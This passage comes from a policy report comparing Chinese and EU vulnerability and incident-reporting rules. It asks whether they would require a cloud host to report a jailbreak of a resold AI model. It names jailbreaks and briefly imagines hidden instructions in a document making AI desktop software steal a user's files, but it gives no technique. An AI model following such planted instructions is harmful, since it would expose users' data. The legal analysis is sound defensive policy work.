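- In 2017 the security company Recorded Future analysed a different database, which state security runs itself. It found signs that the agency had delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them.
- In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and called the new rules a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data does not make a trend.
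- State security requires 151 private companies to supply its database with flaws, at least 1,955 a year by their estimate. This arrangement is separate from the 2021 rules.

Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show that its employees believed security agencies passed flaws from a national hacking contest to contractors, according to Lawfare. Overall, there is good evidence that Chinese intelligence uses flaws that companies and researchers give to the state, but less evidence that it uses those reported under the two-day rule.

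The Log4j case shows how useful such a report could be. If Alibaba had told the ministry about the flaw by 26 November, officials would have known about it two weeks before Apache released its repaired version. The Board found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw before 9 December, so Alibaba's decision to tell Apache first did no known harm.

Early reports can also help defenders. Security companies could use them to detect attacks before a fix exists, but only if the ministry gives them access. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that it does. One of the ministry's databases has a team that helps makers of mobile apps fix their products. US intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but no general US law requires companies to hand flaws over to them.

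### Whether foreign developers hear less from China

A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that the rules "explicitly support" reporting flaws directly to makers, including foreign ones (Insurance Journal, 2025). The text does support this, but there are signs that foreign makers now hear about fewer flaws.

China's national database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso argue that if the industry ministry had been passing reports to the systems' makers, they would have released patches and the flaws would then have appeared in the database. One foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports about its products in return, and that it was hearing about far fewer flaws from China than before.

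This evidence comes from one database and one anonymous company, and American policy had already reduced some reporting. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) found that firms reported significantly fewer flaws after the US put them on a trade blacklist, before China's rules began. The treatment of Alibaba Cloud may also have discouraged researchers. The Board considered Chen's conduct responsible and worried that the treatment would have this effect.

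### Chinese rules for AI hosts in 2026

The 2021 rules still apply, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide. It says the two-day duty falls on network operators, which would include cloud companies, whereas Duan and Xie say it falls on product providers. A host in China would be wise to get legal advice on whether the duty applies to it.

Under separate rules in force since November 2025, anyone operating a network in China must report a "relatively major" cyber incident within four hours, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* (2025). Examples include a leak of at least a million people's personal data or direct losses above 5 million yuan. A cloud company would have to report such an incident on its own network, but a jailbreak that caused no damage would not qualify. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in January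 2026 raised the maximum fines and added the law's first mention of AI, but no detailed duties for AI companies.

China still had no comprehensive AI law at the time of Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law amendments*. The rule that comes closest to binding cloud providers is in China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. These apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, including through a programming interface. A company that finds someone using its service illegally must act against that user, keep records and report to the authorities. It must also report illegal content that the model produces.

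A cloud company that sells access to another lab's model could well count as a provider under these measures. It would then have to report criminal use, which Amazon generally does not have to do in the United States. This duty might even apply if the company's own researchers got the model to write something illegal during a test. The measures contain no specific rule about a dangerous ability that nobody has used.

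China's more recent regulatory activity has had other aims. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, extending it to AI agents and open-source models, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). Earlier versions were guidance without penalties of their own. Mills's two examples of enforcement involve apps that broke rules on labelling AI-generated content, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also names labelling as a main reason enforcement has increased.

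China's state vulnerability databases already include AI products. In April 2026 the database run by state security reported a surge of AI-related flaws over ten days, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in a network product is unsettled. If it does, a Chinese host could tell a foreign lab about a jailbreak of that lab's model, but could not share the details with a group of foreign labs before publication.

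### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" responsible for reporting. The Act presumes a model has such risk when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

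A serious incident is a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it.

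| What happened | Deadline for the first report, once the company knows its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious security breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would not have counted as a serious incident, because nobody is known to have suffered harm. Officials could also learn of a jailbreak through the report that the code's signatories give the AI Office, which explains why a model's risks are acceptable. Signatories must update this report if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. A universal jailbreak of Fable might require an update, but Anthropic would decide whether it did, and it thought Amazon's finding was minor.

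Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers resemble Lutnick's use of export law, except that the AI Act sets out a procedure.

### Whether a host that resells a model is a provider

A cloud company that resells a lab's model unchanged, under the lab's name, is probably neither a provider nor a distributor under the EU AI Act. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Commission guidelines from July 2025 say that a developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to another company's online repository. A paid service like Amazon's Bedrock differs somewhat from a repository, but the same reasoning seems to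 apply.

The definition of a distributor covers only AI systems. Under the Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Even distributors of systems have duties mainly when the system is "high-risk", for example because it screens job applicants.

A host can take on more responsibility by changing the model or building on it. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. When Microsoft puts Claude in its own product, it becomes the provider of that system. It then has the right to complain to the AI Office that Anthropic has broken the Act, but no general duty to report a flaw in Claude.

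The Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to report a serious incident first to the provider, then to any importer or distributor and the authorities. This is close to what Wysopal considered the normal response to Amazon's finding. According to Mills, a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents affecting their products and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification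 within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix is available.

Under the Act, a model that customers reach only over the internet is usually a service, but an app that people install is a product. The Act can also cover the developer's servers that the app needs to work. Anthropic might therefore have to report some flaws in Claude's desktop software. The clearest example would be a flaw through which hidden instructions in a document made the software steal a user's files.

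The duty applies less clearly to a jailbreak, since the person using it is usually the account holder. Lawyers could argue over whether the duty applies when a criminal jailbreaks Claude to attack a hospital. Amazon's finding would not have triggered the duty, because the Act's preamble excludes flaws found in good-faith testing.

From December 2027, the Act will also require a distributor that learns of a vulnerability in a product to tell the manufacturer without undue delay, and to tell the authorities immediately if the product presents a significant cybersecurity risk. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component will have to tell the component's maintainer. Under this rule, Alibaba would have had to tell Apache about the Log4j flaw if it had found it in a product it sold in Europe. These duties would apply to a host that sold downloadable AI software, but probably not to one that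 sold only access to a model.

The NIS2 directive treats cloud companies as operators and requires them to report significant incidents to national authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Under detailed EU rules, an incident is significant if, for example, a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

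As with the US laws on reporting attacks, a jailbreak alone would not require a report, but using a jailbroken model to break into the host's own systems probably would. NIS2 also allows voluntary reports of threats and near misses, so if Amazon were European, it could have sent its finding to a national response team without having to choose which official to contact.

### The Chinese and European systems compared

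| | China's vulnerability rules | EU AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The product's provider | The lab, if its model has systemic risk | The manufacturer | The cloud company, as operator |
| What triggers the duty | Learning of a flaw | Serious harm | Malicious use of a flaw, or a severe incident | A significant incident affecting its service |
| Whether the maker hears first | A finder may tell it first, and it then has two days to tell the ministry | Yes, because the lab makes the report | Yes, because the manufacturer makes the report | Not necessarily, because the host need not tell the lab |
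| Limits on the state's use | Few public ones, and the ministry must share reports with other state bodies | Confidentiality and protection of trade secrets | Limits on sharing, but apparently no explicit ban on intelligence use | Confidentiality, and reporting does not in itself increase liability |

None of these laws would clearly have required Amazon to report on 11 June. The Chinese rules would have come closest, if they cover jailbreaks. Under those rules, Anthropic would have had two days to tell the government after hearing from Amazon. Officials would have learned of the finding almost as quickly as they did, but from Anthropic, the company that could test it against other models.

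The European laws mostly require reports only after harm or an attack, so the state learns later about flaws that nobody has used. That delay is a problem for a model whose first serious misuse could be a disaster. China's rule avoids the delay but tells the state about flaws that have not yet been repaired. A jailbreak is probably less useful to a spy agency than a flaw like the one in Log4j, because a lab can block a known technique for all its users at once, whereas thousands of companies had to update Log4j separately.

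Europe's protections against misuse by the state are also incomplete. In 2023, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that the Cyber Resilience Act would give dozens of government bodies early knowledge of unpatched software flaws. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks. The final Act lets a response team cite security grounds to delay passing a report to other countries, but it does not appear to include that ban. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which limits how far such a ban could bind their intelligence services.
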